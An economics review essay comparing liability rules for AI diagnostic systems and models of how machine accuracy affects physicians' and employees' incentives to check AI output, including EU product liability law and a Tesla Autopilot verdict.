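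The developer can use the price to show the physician which outcome it has in mind. De Chiara and colleagues point out that a high price does not prove high quality here, because that would generally require a better system to cost more to produce per unit, and this developer spends on accuracy before the sale. But a physician who intends to check must expect an accuracy of 30% at most, and a system of that quality is worth no more than 0.77 to them. Anyone who pays 1.10 must therefore be planning not to check, and the developer's best choice for such a customer is 44.2% accuracy. A physician who reasons this way will accept the price of 1.10 and be right to do so.

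They might also refuse to pay 1.10, which would be just as consistent. If the developer expects no sale, it has no reason to improve the system, so the suspicion that it isn't worth 1.10 proves correct. In and Wright (2018), in *Signaling Private Choices*, found that a broad class of games in which one party makes both a hidden choice and a visible one, such as a price, normally have a great many equilibria. To narrow these down, they propose keeping only the equilibria that survive a particular reordering of that party's moves. If the developer in the example posts its price first and chooses accuracy afterwards, both outcomes survive, so reordering alone doesn't rule out either one.

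The drop in the worked example depends on an assumption about what physicians expect. If they keep trusting the system after their training, they don't use their new skill, and accuracy stays at 44.2%, joint profit at 0.69 and the chance of harm at 8.4%. The gradual decline doesn't depend on this assumption, because wherever physicians do check, the developer's incentive is (1 − m)qH/2, which shrinks as they get better at checking.

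The drop in accuracy does not always depend on what the parties expect at the outset. Suppose a check costs 0.08 instead of 0.1. Up to a catch rate of about 66%, the only equilibrium is the one without checking. Between 66% and 84%, there is also an equilibrium with checking and lower accuracy. Above 84%, only that second equilibrium remains, because the physician would check even a system with an accuracy of 44.2%. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 90% at this cost therefore lowers accuracy from 44.2% to 26.9% and joint profit from 0.69 to 0.65. Proposition 3 is right that better checking can do damage, but condition (5) is the wrong test for when it does.

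### Physicians who differ, and effort that varies

The sudden drop also depends on the assumption that a check has a single cost and catch rate, so the physician either checks or doesn't. Other models allow the amount of checking to vary. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), those who deploy AI systems choose how much to verify, and each unit of verification costs more than the last. In Huang and colleagues' model, a small reward for each unit of verification makes more workers verify and narrows the range of abilities for which delegating to the AI lowers quality, though the effect differs between workers.

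A developer with many customers responds to the average share of faults they catch. If half of the physicians check with a catch rate of 80%, the developer invests as if all of them caught 40% of faults, and accuracy in the example is 36.5%. When physicians differ in how much their time is worth, they start checking a few at a time as training improves, so accuracy falls gradually. It can still fall suddenly if many physicians would start checking at about the same level of accuracy, because each one who starts lowers the developer's investment, which gives the others more reason to check.

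Only the catch rate enters the developer's rule, so a hospital that rewards verification should expect some loss of accuracy in the systems it buys, provided it is a large enough customer for the developer to notice. A quicker way of checking (a lower k) that catches no more faults than before leaves both investment rules unchanged, and lowers accuracy only because more physicians check.

### Rival developers and repeat customers

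De Chiara and colleagues model a single developer and leave competition to future work. Whether competition would increase investment depends on what buyers can see. In *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026), sellers compete on quality at a fixed price, and buyers get a noisy signal of each product's quality before they choose. A seller that cuts quality is less likely to produce the best signal, which hurts it more when it has more rivals. More sellers therefore either raise quality or, where quality stays the same, make buyers more willing to buy. But if the signals are too noisy, nobody trades, however many sellers there are. The physician in De Chiara and colleagues' model gets no such signal, so adding developers would not by itself give any of them a reason to invest.

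If physicians could see some evidence of a system's accuracy, such as independent test results, a more accurate system would win sales. This incentive would remain even when physicians check the system's output, so it would raise accuracy at every catch rate. The incentive from compensation would still shrink as checking improved, so accuracy would decline from a higher starting point.

Competition can also weaken a developer's incentive to invest in accuracy. In *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua 2017), a firm invests in safety partly to protect its reputation, and a good reputation is worth less when competing products are more alike. The same could be true of AI systems that physicians regard as interchangeable.

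The model also ends after one sale, whereas most software companies want their customers to renew. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models repeat business. Competing firms buy answers from AI models, can verify them out of the customer's sight, and resell them. A customer who receives a hallucinated answer leaves for good. If the firms care nothing about the future, they do no verification. If they care enough, verification is worthwhile because it protects future earnings from their customers. This requires a price above cost, since otherwise losing a customer would not reduce profits.

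A developer that depends on renewals would have a similar reason to invest in accuracy, on top of any compensation. If customers leave only after a missed fault has done harm, better checking weakens that reason by making departures rarer, and losing a customer has the same effect as a larger H. If customers also leave over faults they caught in time, checking does not protect the developer from losing them.

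Iyidogan and Ozkes also give an example of substitution inside a single firm. The firm can choose between a model that hallucinates in 20% of cases and one that hallucinates in 13% but has six times the fee. When fewer than about 26% of customers have a lot to lose from an error, the firm buys the cheaper model and verifies more. Above that share, it buys the more accurate model.

### A developer that cannot pay

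The analysis so far assumes that the developer can pay for all the harm it causes, but a company with few assets cannot. If the developer in the example can pay only 2 of the 5 owed to each injured patient, its incentive without checking falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Accuracy is then 32.7% without checking and 26.5% with it. Better checking can therefore lower accuracy by about 6 percentage points instead of 15, because the developer already had less reason to invest. Patients now bear part of the harm themselves, so joint profit no longer measures everyone's welfare.

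De Chiara and colleagues note that if a party could not pay damages, this would change which liability rule is best and might call for regulation in advance. The problem is worst for rare disasters. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, consider products such as self-driving vehicles, which carry a small risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. For losses of that size, the H in the developer's investment rule is the amount the company can pay, which may be a small fraction of the damage.

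## How liability rules change the trade-off

If a developer has to compensate injured patients, it has a reason to invest in accuracy, but the physician using its system has less reason to check. If the physician pays instead, the physician checks more and the developer may stop investing. De Chiara and colleagues compare these two rules with a third, under which the developer pays only if the physician checked. They also briefly consider splitting the damages.

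The paper's numerical example can be used to compare all four rules. An operation is worth 4 to the physician and goes wrong in 30% of patients. Each failure causes the patient harm of 20 and costs the physician 4 in reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of faults. Raising accuracy by x from a baseline of a₀ costs 5(1 + a₀)²x². The paper plots only the first two rules, but figures for the other two can be calculated from its formulas. Joint profit again measures everyone's welfare, because injured patients receive full compensation. The rows for the third rule assume that the physician can prove in court what the check found.

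| Baseline | Who compensates the patient | Physician checks | Accuracy | Chance of harm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Physician | Yes | 40% | 1.8% | 0.81 |
| 40% | Developer | No | 55.3% | 6.7% | 0.60 |
| 40% | Developer, if the physician checked | Yes | 43.1% | 1.7% | 0.90 |
| 40% | Each pays half | No | 47.7% | 7.9% | 0.44 |
| 80% | Physician | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89.3% | 1.6% | 2.19 |
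| 80% | Developer, if the physician checked | Yes | 81.9% | 0.5% | 2.10 |
| 80% | Each pays half | No | 84.6% | 2.3% | 2.09 |

### When the physician pays

Under operator liability, a failed operation costs the physician 24, with 20 in compensation and 4 in lost reputation. Nobody else is left with a loss, so the physician takes every cost and benefit into account when deciding whether to check and whether to operate. Both decisions are therefore socially efficient (Remark 1 of De Chiara and colleagues). In the illustration, the physician checks any system whose accuracy lies between 14% and 89%, doesn't use a less accurate one, and uses a more accurate one without checking it.

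Remark 1 covers one physician and one system. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that each operator's checking also produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that other operators use. An operator who gets only part of that benefit checks too little, even when they pay for all the harm they cause.

The developer invests nothing under this rule (Remark 3), because it owes no compensation and cannot charge for improvements that the physician doesn't see. With a baseline of 40%, a physician who expected 60% would pay up to 1.43, but the developer would collect that price without improving anything. The physician therefore expects 40% and pays 0.81. The same reasoning rules out any other expectation above the baseline.

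### When the developer pays

Under developer liability the physician risks only their reputation, which in the illustration is too little to make them check.

A physician with more to lose may check under either rule, but developer liability leads them to check at the wrong levels of accuracy (Proposition 1). The physician in the earlier worked example loses 14 in reputation when an operation does a patient 5 of harm, and catches 80% of faults after training. This physician would check systems with an accuracy between 7.5% and 90% if they owed the compensation, but only between 2.5% and 30% if the developer owed it. Under developer liability, they therefore trust a system they ought to check when its accuracy is between 30% and 90%. Between 2.5% and 7.5%, they check and then use a system they ought not to use at all, because they lose only reputation when the patient is harmed.

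According to Proposition 1, developer liability can also make physicians too cautious, because a physician who expects not to check and worries about their reputation may refuse a system that they would have used and checked under operator liability. This cannot happen in the model as written. At any given accuracy, a physician who no longer owes compensation is at least as well off as before whatever they do, including checking, so a system that was worth using is still worth using. Together, the paper's conditions for this case require a catch rate above 100%.

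Operator liability can produce a higher joint profit than developer liability only if checking is worth its cost and baseline accuracy is in the range where a liable physician would check (Proposition 2). Operator liability never leads to investment, and outside that range it doesn't lead to checking either. Within the range, in the illustration, operator liability is better when baseline accuracy is below about 65%, and developer liability is better above that. Checking adds less as the machine makes fewer errors, but each further unit of accuracy in an unchecked system saves a liable developer the same amount of compensation.

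A liability rule that suits today's systems may therefore be wrong for their successors. Rules are compared here by joint profit. With a baseline of 80%, developer liability raises the chance of harm from 0.6% to 1.6%, but it still yields the higher joint profit because the physician spends no time on checking and operates successfully on 66% of patients instead of 57%. This is a gain for society only if the injured patients receive full compensation.

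These comparisons concern operations too dangerous to perform without further information. For safer operations, the physician follows favourable advice without checking under either rule, and developer liability is always better because only that rule leads to investment (Proposition 5).

### When the developer pays only if the physician checked

The third rule makes the physician liable unless they checked the advice. If they checked but missed a fault, the developer pays. This gives the physician a strong reason to check. With a baseline of 40%, this rule produces the highest joint profit of the four.

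Shifting liability to the developer when the physician checks and finds no fault also leads to too much checking. In the illustration, the physician checks systems that are up to 93% accurate, although checking is worthwhile only up to 89%. Above 93% nobody checks, so the developer never pays and has no reason to invest. In safer operations, a physician may check purely to shift liability. De Chiara and colleagues find that this waste is more likely when the physician is bad at finding faults, because a physician who finds one keeps the liability.

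The rule also requires a court to establish that the physician checked, which is difficult when the only evidence is a signature. The court may also need to know what the check found. If it can't establish that, a physician with little reputation at stake will check, ignore any fault, operate anyway and leave the developer to pay. With a baseline of 40%, joint profit then falls from 0.90 to 0.48, and operator liability gives the highest joint profit of these rules, at 0.81.

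According to Proposition 4, when physicians can prove that they checked, operator liability can be preferable to both forms of developer liability only if checking is worthwhile, the baseline lies in the range where a liable physician would check, the physician has little reputation at stake, and a court cannot verify what the check found. De Chiara and colleagues stress that some of these conditions may be easy to meet, although the list looks restrictive. They also stress that litigation over who checked what could be unreasonably expensive.

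### When they share the damages

Splitting the damages between the physician and the developer seems to give the physician some reason to check and the developer some reason to invest. Each party's incentive grows with its share. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best split depends on whether checking or investment matters more.

Splitting liability can also lose both benefits, as it does in their example. If each party pays half, a failed operation costs the physician 14. Giving up an operation after finding a fault saves the physician only 0.2 on average (0.3 × 14 − 4). A check costs the same 0.2 and often finds nothing, so the physician never checks. Each improvement also saves the developer only half the compensation it would under full liability. With a baseline of 40%, joint profit is 0.44, lower than when either party pays for everything.

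If the physician pays 60% of the damages instead, each fault they find saves them 0.8. They check, the developer invests a little, and joint profit is 0.85, slightly more than under operator liability. But with a baseline of 80%, a physician who pays the same share doesn't check. A court that divided damages by a fixed formula would have to revise it as the technology improved.

The parties can sometimes reallocate liability themselves. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if they were sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the developer to further investment, because it then bears the cost of infringements it could have prevented.

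### When buyers can see accuracy

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, operator liability is ideal as long as users judge accuracy correctly. Accuracy here means the probability that the prediction is correct, so a coin toss is 50% accurate.

In their medical case, where the physician investigates whether treatment would help, the expected loss after a positive prediction is (1 − a)(1 − (1 − v)e)c. Here v is again the chance that treatment would help an ill patient, and c the harm from treating a healthy one. If the developer pays a share s of the damages, the physician bears the remaining 1 − s. They increase their effort until another unit costs as much as it saves them:

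marginal cost of effort = (1 − s)(1 − a)(1 − v)c

The right side shrinks as accuracy rises, because investigating helps only when the prediction is wrong. It also shrinks as the developer's share grows.

For example, suppose half of all patients are ill, v is 50%, and c is 100. Treating an ill patient who can benefit is worth 100, and effort costs 10e². A physician who bears all the damages chooses e = 2.5(1 − a). They find out in half of cases whether treatment would help when accuracy is 80%, but in only a quarter when it is 90%.

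Suppose the developer pays half the damages and accuracy is 80%. At the physician's current level of effort, one more percentage point of accuracy prevents 0.69 of expected loss. Half of this benefits the physician, who can see the improvement and pays a higher price for it. The other half reduces the developer's own damages, so before the physician's effort changes, the developer gains the full social value of the improvement. But the physician responds with less effort, which raises expected loss by 0.06, and the developer pays half of that. Its net gain is therefore 0.66, so it chooses slightly lower accuracy than it would if effort stayed the same. The effect would be larger if the physician's effort prevented a larger share of the harm.

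Obidzinski and Oytana describe this as accuracy below the social optimum, which is true for a given level of physician effort. But in their model the developer captures the whole joint gain through the price, so it chooses the same accuracy as a social planner who could not control the physician's effort. Sharing the damages is harmful because the physician makes too little effort, and the lower accuracy is a sensible response to that. If the physician bears all the damages, s is zero and the problem disappears.

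The disagreement with De Chiara and colleagues comes almost entirely from whether buyers can see the machine's accuracy. They state in Remark 5 that operator liability leads to efficient investment and decisions if accuracy is public. In their illustration with a baseline of 40%, the developer would then raise accuracy to 55.7%, the physician would still check, and joint profit would be 1.05. None of the four rules in the table does as well when accuracy is private.

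Under operator liability, investment depends on how much the price rises when accuracy improves by a point. The price rises by the full value of the improvement to the user in Obidzinski and Oytana's basic case, but not at all in De Chiara and colleagues' model. Real markets lie between these two cases. For example, buyers of a diagnostic system may see published test results but not how the system performs on their own patients.

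### Users who overestimate accuracy

The case for making users pay all the damages weakens when they trust the machine too much. Such users underestimate how often its predictions are wrong, so they put too little effort into checking them, whatever their share of the damages.

The effect on the developer's investment depends on how users' beliefs respond to improvements. Suppose physicians always believe the error rate is half its true value. When accuracy is 80%, they believe it is 90%, and even with full liability they make half as much effort as they should. If accuracy rises by one percentage point, they believe it has risen by only half a point. The improvement prevents 0.69 of expected loss, but the price rises by only 0.34, so the developer underinvests. If users instead overestimate each improvement, the developer overinvests because customers pay too much for improvements (Obidzinski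 and Oytana, Proposition 2).

Underinvestment is the more likely problem for very accurate systems. Users cannot believe that accuracy exceeds 100%, so any overestimate must shrink to zero as accuracy approaches that limit. As it shrinks, users' beliefs must rise more slowly, on average, than accuracy.

Making the developer pay part of the damages can help, because the developer knows the true error rate. In the example, giving the developer a 10% share raises its gain from another point of accuracy from 0.34 to 0.38. But it also reduces the physician's effort, which was already too low, from 0.25 to 0.225. Obidzinski and Oytana therefore don't recommend any particular split. When beliefs about accuracy rise faster than accuracy itself, accuracy is too high, and a larger developer share lowers it. Physicians may then make more effort. When beliefs rise more slowly than accuracy, a larger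 developer share could in principle raise or lower accuracy.

Correcting customers' mistaken beliefs directly would be simpler, but a monopolist that profits from their trust has no reason to do it. A developer with competitors might at least want to correct customers' beliefs about the competitors' products.

### Users who cannot pay, and machines that leave them less to do

Operator liability also fails if the operator can't afford the damages. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) covers products such as guns and cars, whose safety buyers can observe. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, making them solely liable is ideal. The price and their expected damages together reflect the full social cost, so they take proper care, demand the right safety features, and buy the right quantity.

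One proposal for users with limited assets is residual-manufacturer liability, under which the user pays as much as they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. If a physician has assets of 12 and the harm is 20, the physician pays 12 and the manufacturer pays 8. The physician still takes too little care, but more than if the manufacturer paid everything. The manufacturer invests efficiently because it and its customer together bear the whole loss. Compulsory insurance for users could lead to the right number of sales, but by itself would not make users more careful or products safer.

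This rule can backfire when users differ. It raises the price for everyone, and if careful users are more sensitive to price than dangerous ones, the careful users leave the market first. Hay and Spier show that society may then do better with user liability alone, even though some users can't pay damages.

Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving vehicles, whose developers also choose how much control to leave to the user. A more autonomous machine gives the user fewer opportunities to prevent harm. They find that developers may make their products too autonomous, and that making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can reduce this. Doing so can be worthwhile even if it reduces spending on research and development. For research aimed at extreme risks, however, liability cannot achieve full efficiency, and Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting those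 risks can perform better.

### A jury divides the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a court can divide liability between a maker and a supervising user. In 2019 a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver's attention. The driver reached for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensatory damages at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

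Tesla's bill was almost twice the compensatory damages for the whole accident, even though the percentages suggest a shared rule in which the driver pays most of the damages. As an incentive for the developer, the verdict is therefore closer to the liability above actual harm that Chen and Hua consider than to a one-third share. A single verdict is weak evidence about incentives overall, though, because those depend on what a developer expects to pay across all accidents, including the many that never reach a jury.

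### European law in December 2026

From 9 December 2026, the revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must then compensate people injured by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, explains that manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates for as long as they control the software. Member states must write the directive into national law, and some are late. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

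The directive is closest to the developer liability rule in the table, but it covers less than the models assume. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money, so a customer whose AI agent makes a bad trade gets no compensation under it. Liability also requires a defect, meaning that the product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A diagnostic system with a 5% error rate might meet that expectation. Its developer would then owe nothing for the errors, and the directive would give it no reason to reduce them.

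The physician's own liability still depends on national law. If a defective system and a careless physician both contribute to an injury, the physician's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. National law then determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of the money from the physician. The physician's final share, and therefore their reason to check, can vary between countries. The developer can do little to avoid its liability to the patient by contract, because the directive bars manufacturers from excluding it.

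A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove against operators as well as developers, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the gap that worries supporters of new rules, which is in effect operator liability: the person who approves the final step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

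### Do separate minimum duties help?

The EU's AI Act regulates human checking and machine accuracy directly instead of relying on damages. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed both to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

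A legal minimum for accuracy can correct the main weakness of operator liability. In De Chiara and colleagues' illustration, with a baseline accuracy of 40%, a developer that owes no compensation invests nothing, and joint profit is 0.81. If the law required an accuracy of 50%, the physician would still check and joint profit would rise to 1.02, close to the 1.05 it would reach if accuracy were public. Any minimum up to about 71% would be better than none, so the regulator wouldn't need to find the exact optimum.

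Under developer liability, the same kind of minimum can end checking altogether. In the earlier worked example, the trained physician checks only systems with an accuracy of 30% or less, and the developer supplies 28.8%. If the law required at least 40%, the physician would stop checking and the developer would choose 44.2%, as it did before the training. Joint profit would be slightly higher than without the minimum, but the chance of harm would be four times as high.

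A minimum duty to check would prevent this if anyone could enforce it. Article 14 ensures that a physician is able to check, and a separate provision of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Neither ensures that the physician reads carefully. A regulator can test a system's accuracy but, like a court, has difficulty observing a physician's effort. Strict rules on paperwork could produce the kind of checking that physicians do under the third liability rule when nobody can verify what they found.

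Accuracy standards also have problems. Obidzinski and Oytana discuss a rule that makes the developer liable only if accuracy falls below a set minimum. The regulator may not know what level is best, since developers usually know more about which improvements are feasible. Developers may misjudge how courts will interpret a vague standard such as "appropriate". Courts may also find it expensive to establish how much a developer really invested. And if users' mistaken beliefs have led the developer to overinvest, a minimum does not correct this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) cites work by Laufer and others on a more basic danger, that a safety rule can reduce investment when model suppliers and the firms that build on their models have different incentives.

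The duty to declare accuracy may be more useful than the required minimum. If buyers can rely on the declared figure, developers can charge more for a more accurate system. Operator liability then encourages developers to invest in accuracy and operators to check the system's output, and the regulator doesn't need to know the right level of accuracy. This depends on the figure describing the system's performance in the buyer's own work. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the developer's tests still has to guess how accurate the system will be for them.

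## How a more accurate machine lowers human checking

Operators also learn from a published accuracy figure how rarely a check will find an error, so an employer who wants them to keep checking may have to pay them far more as the machine improves. Economists first worked out this effect for managers and their subordinates.

### Initiative under a well-informed manager

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a manager and a subordinate who have to choose among several projects. The projects look alike at first and at least one would be disastrous, so neither wants to pick blindly. Each can put in effort to learn what the projects are worth. Their interests overlap, but they may not prefer the same project.

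The manager has formal authority, the right to decide. But a manager who has learned nothing does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because any other choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, meaning effective control over the decision. One of the paper's examples is a company whose top executives often rubber-stamp its divisions' projects.

The subordinate's effort affects the decision only when the manager has learned nothing. A better-informed manager overrules more often, so the subordinate makes less effort. The manager can restore the subordinate's initiative by giving up the right to decide, but then loses control. Having too many subordinates to supervise also encourages their initiative, and Aghion and Tirole find that the best organisations always have managers who are in some sense overloaded.

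By these definitions, a physician who signs off a machine's diagnosis without checking it has only formal authority.

### Replacing the manager's knowledge with a machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by replacing the manager's research with a machine that costs nothing to run. The machine finds the employer's favourite option with probability a, and otherwise finds nothing. A person, such as a hiring manager, has probability e of learning what every option is worth, and a higher e takes more effort from the person. If both fail, the employer makes no choice and gains nothing.

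Accuracy here instead means the chance that the machine finds the best option. When it fails, it makes no recommendation, so everyone can see the failure. The person also searches for a good option independently and does not inspect the machine's output for faults, so the model does not cover cases where someone overlooks a fault in a plausible answer. As before, a decision goes wrong only if both the machine and the person fail.

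Let b be the person's gain if the employer adopts the person's favourite option, and βb their gain from the employer's favourite, where β is at most 1. If the machine has the final say, the person's search matters only when the machine finds nothing. They increase their effort until

marginal cost of effort = (1 − a)b

If the person has the final say, a successful search always determines the choice. An unsuccessful one leaves them with the machine's recommendation, which is worth βb and is available with probability a. They then increase their effort until

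marginal cost of effort = (1 − aβ)b

Both right-hand sides shrink as accuracy rises, so the person puts in less effort whoever has the final say. The decline is slower when the person has it, unless they like the employer's favourite as much as their own. If accuracy is 80% and β is 50%, the last unit of effort is worth 0.2b to a person the machine can overrule and 0.6b to a person who has the final say.

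### When an imperfect machine is worse than none

The employer benefits from a better machine but loses some of the person's effort. The loss can be larger than the benefit even if both want the same thing. Suppose they have the same favourite option, the machine has the final say, effort costs e²/2, and b is 1. The person then chooses e = 1 − a. The employer gains B if either of them finds the option, so

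employer's payoff = [a + (1 − a)²]B

Without a machine, the person always finds the best option and the employer gets B. A machine that succeeds half the time halves the person's effort, which lowers the employer's payoff to 0.75B. The payoff returns to B only if the machine is perfect.

An extra percentage point of machine accuracy helps the employer only in cases where the person would have failed. It also lowers the person's chance of success by one point, which hurts only in cases where the machine fails. When the machine is 20% accurate, it fails in 80% of cases and the person fails in 20%, so the extra point does four times as much harm as good. Above 50% accuracy, the extra point does more good than harm.

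These figures assume an unusually motivated person who never fails when working alone. Athey and colleagues derive a general condition under which the employer always prefers a better machine. With shared interests and an effort cost of e²/2, the condition holds if the person succeeds in at most half of cases when working alone. If b is 0.5, the person succeeds half the time without a machine, and every improvement in the machine helps. If b is 0.8, the machine has to succeed in more than 75% of cases to be better than no machine. The result also depends on how strongly effort responds to the machine's accuracy. If b is 1 but effort costs e⁴/4, which rises more steeply near full effort, the payoff at 50% accuracy is 0.90B instead of 0.75B.

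The employer loses from the machine, but the person gains by saving effort. With b equal to 1 and the original cost of effort, the person's own payoff rises from 0.5 without a machine to 0.625 with one that succeeds half the time. The two together are worse off only if B is larger than 0.5, meaning the employer has more than half as much at stake as the person, which seems likely in most jobs.

### Why an employer might choose a less reliable machine

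In this example, the employer's payoff first falls and then rises as the machine becomes more accurate. An employer who can choose any accuracy up to some technical limit will therefore choose either the best available machine or none.

Deliberately choosing a less accurate machine makes sense if human effort stays steady as accuracy rises and then drops sharply, as it does when people either check or don't. The physician in the earlier example, whose $50 check catches 80% of faults, checks any system that is at most 93.75% accurate. A 93% accurate system therefore has an error rate of 1.4% after checking, while a 97% accurate one goes unchecked and has an error rate of 3%. A hospital that cares only about errors would prefer the 93% system to any unchecked system less than 98.6% accurate.

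Athey and colleagues call a machine "unreliable AI" if it has the final say but the employer keeps it less accurate than it could be. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), a Stanford HAI article about the model, says the ideal machine of this type makes bad decisions often enough to keep the people working with it alert.

The employer can also leave the machine as it is and give the person the final say. Suppose the person's favourite option is worth 90% as much to the employer as the employer's own favourite, and β is 50%. If the machine succeeds half the time, the person succeeds in 75% of cases when they have the final say and 50% when the machine has it. The employer gets 0.80B instead of about 0.73B, but would get 0.90B without a machine. Once the machine succeeds in more than 87.5% of cases, the employer does better by giving the machine the final say.

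For effort costs of this form, Athey and colleagues conclude instead that the machine should have the final say whenever it is imperfect enough for the choice between human and machine to be in doubt. That result comes from an algebraic error that inverts the ratio between the two levels of effort. Their more general point, that people try harder when they decide for themselves, does not depend on the error.

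Athey and her coauthors propose "antagonistic AI", a machine biased towards options that the person dislikes. The person keeps the final say, and searches harder to avoid being left with the machine's choice. In the Stanford article, Athey uses hiring as an example. A system trained on the past choices of biased managers imitates those choices, so the managers can relax. A system without the bias may lead them to read every application so that they can argue for candidates who resemble themselves, which is the favouritism the employer was trying to prevent. If the employer lets the system overrule the managers instead, the choices are fairer, but the managers have little motivation to read the applications.

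Later models have produced similar results in other settings. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one by Lu and Tomlin, in which managers put less effort into forecasting demand once their firm has a prediction machine. The firm then has to weigh the value of showing managers the machine's predictions against the loss of their effort.

Making a machine less accurate can keep people alert, but it also adds errors, and people miss some of them. An employer would normally prefer to keep the more accurate machine and pay people to check it.

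### Paying for correct answers

An employer can often find out later whether an answer was right but can't see how hard someone checked it, so the obvious way to pay checkers is by results. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that paying by results becomes more expensive as machines improve, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin and colleagues extend the result. In their model, the checker knows the machine's error rate and the pay rule, and decides how much effort to make. Suppose the catch rate equals effort, effort costs e²/2, and the employer pays a bonus w for each correct output. The checker's expected gain is

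w[1 − (1 − a)(1 − e)] − e²/2

A unit of effort raises the chance of a correct output by 1 − a, because effort makes no difference when the machine is already right. The checker therefore chooses e = w(1 − a). To keep effort at 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct output if the machine errs in 10% of cases, and 50 if it errs in 1%. The table shows the cost to the employer of maintaining this effort, which costs the checker 0.125 per output in every row.

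| Machine error rate | Bonus per correct output | Average pay per output | Average pay with no effort | Faults caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 50 | 95 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

Nearly all of the checker's pay is for answers the machine got right. In every row, effort earns the checker an extra 0.25 per output, but the employer can't offer that 0.25 without also paying for the machine's correct answers. Each tenfold drop in the error rate multiplies the pay per output by about ten and the pay per fault caught by about a hundred.

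The first theorem of Yin and colleagues generalises this example. If pay depends linearly on the number of correct outputs, and the checker cares only about average earnings, then the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − a). The employer can't reduce this pay by verifying only a random sample of outputs, because if it verifies one output in ten, the bonus on each verified output has to be ten times as large.

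The high cost depends on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. If checkers could lose money, a fine of 5 per wrong output would produce the same effort at an error rate of 10%, and a fine of 50 would do so at 1%. The average fine would be only 0.25 per output in both cases. Liability for damages works like a fine, but the harm to a patient doesn't grow tenfold when the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%. A liable physician therefore still checks less as the machine improves. If an employer made up the difference with larger fines, the fines would soon exceed what most employees could pay.

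### More complicated pay rules

The second theorem of Yin and colleagues shows that the pay needed still grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100% under nonlinear rules, such as a prize for reaching a target. It covers every rule that depends only on which outputs are correct and never pays less for more correct outputs. The lower bound is much weaker than for linear rules, however. For a checker who cares only about average earnings, it rises with the logarithm of 1/(1 − a), so a tenfold drop in the error rate adds a fixed amount to the bound instead of multiplying it by ten.

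The theorem's proof also requires the same pay rule to sustain effort at every level of machine accuracy, but an employer who knows the accuracy can tailor the rule to it. If the machine errs in 1% of cases, for example, the employer can pay 82 for each batch of 100 outputs that has no errors and nothing for any other batch. Without checking, only 37% of batches would be error-free, so the checker has a good reason to look for faults. The checker again chooses an effort of 0.5, but average pay is about 0.50 per output instead of 49.75.

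This is a large saving, but it has serious drawbacks. The checker earns nothing for 39% of batches despite making the intended effort, which few people would accept without extra pay for the risk. The employer has to know the right answer to all 100 cases. The batches also have to grow as the machine improves, because the paradox eventually returns for any fixed batch size. With an accuracy of 99.99%, for example, a prize for 100 flawless outputs would again cost about 50 per output.

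### What employers do when checking costs too much

Knowledge at Wharton, published by Bastani and Cachon's business school, lists three ways a rational employer may respond to the paradox. The employer may delay or limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Each can be the employer's best choice even when a good machine with a careful checker would produce the best results.

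An employer can also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. In an invented example, a careful employee always produces good output, worth 21 to the firm, at a personal cost of 3. A casual one produces it 80% of the time at a cost of 2. If the firm pays only for good output, careful work earns the employee an extra 20% of the wage on average and costs them 1 more, so the wage must be at least 1/0.2 = 5 to make careful work worthwhile.

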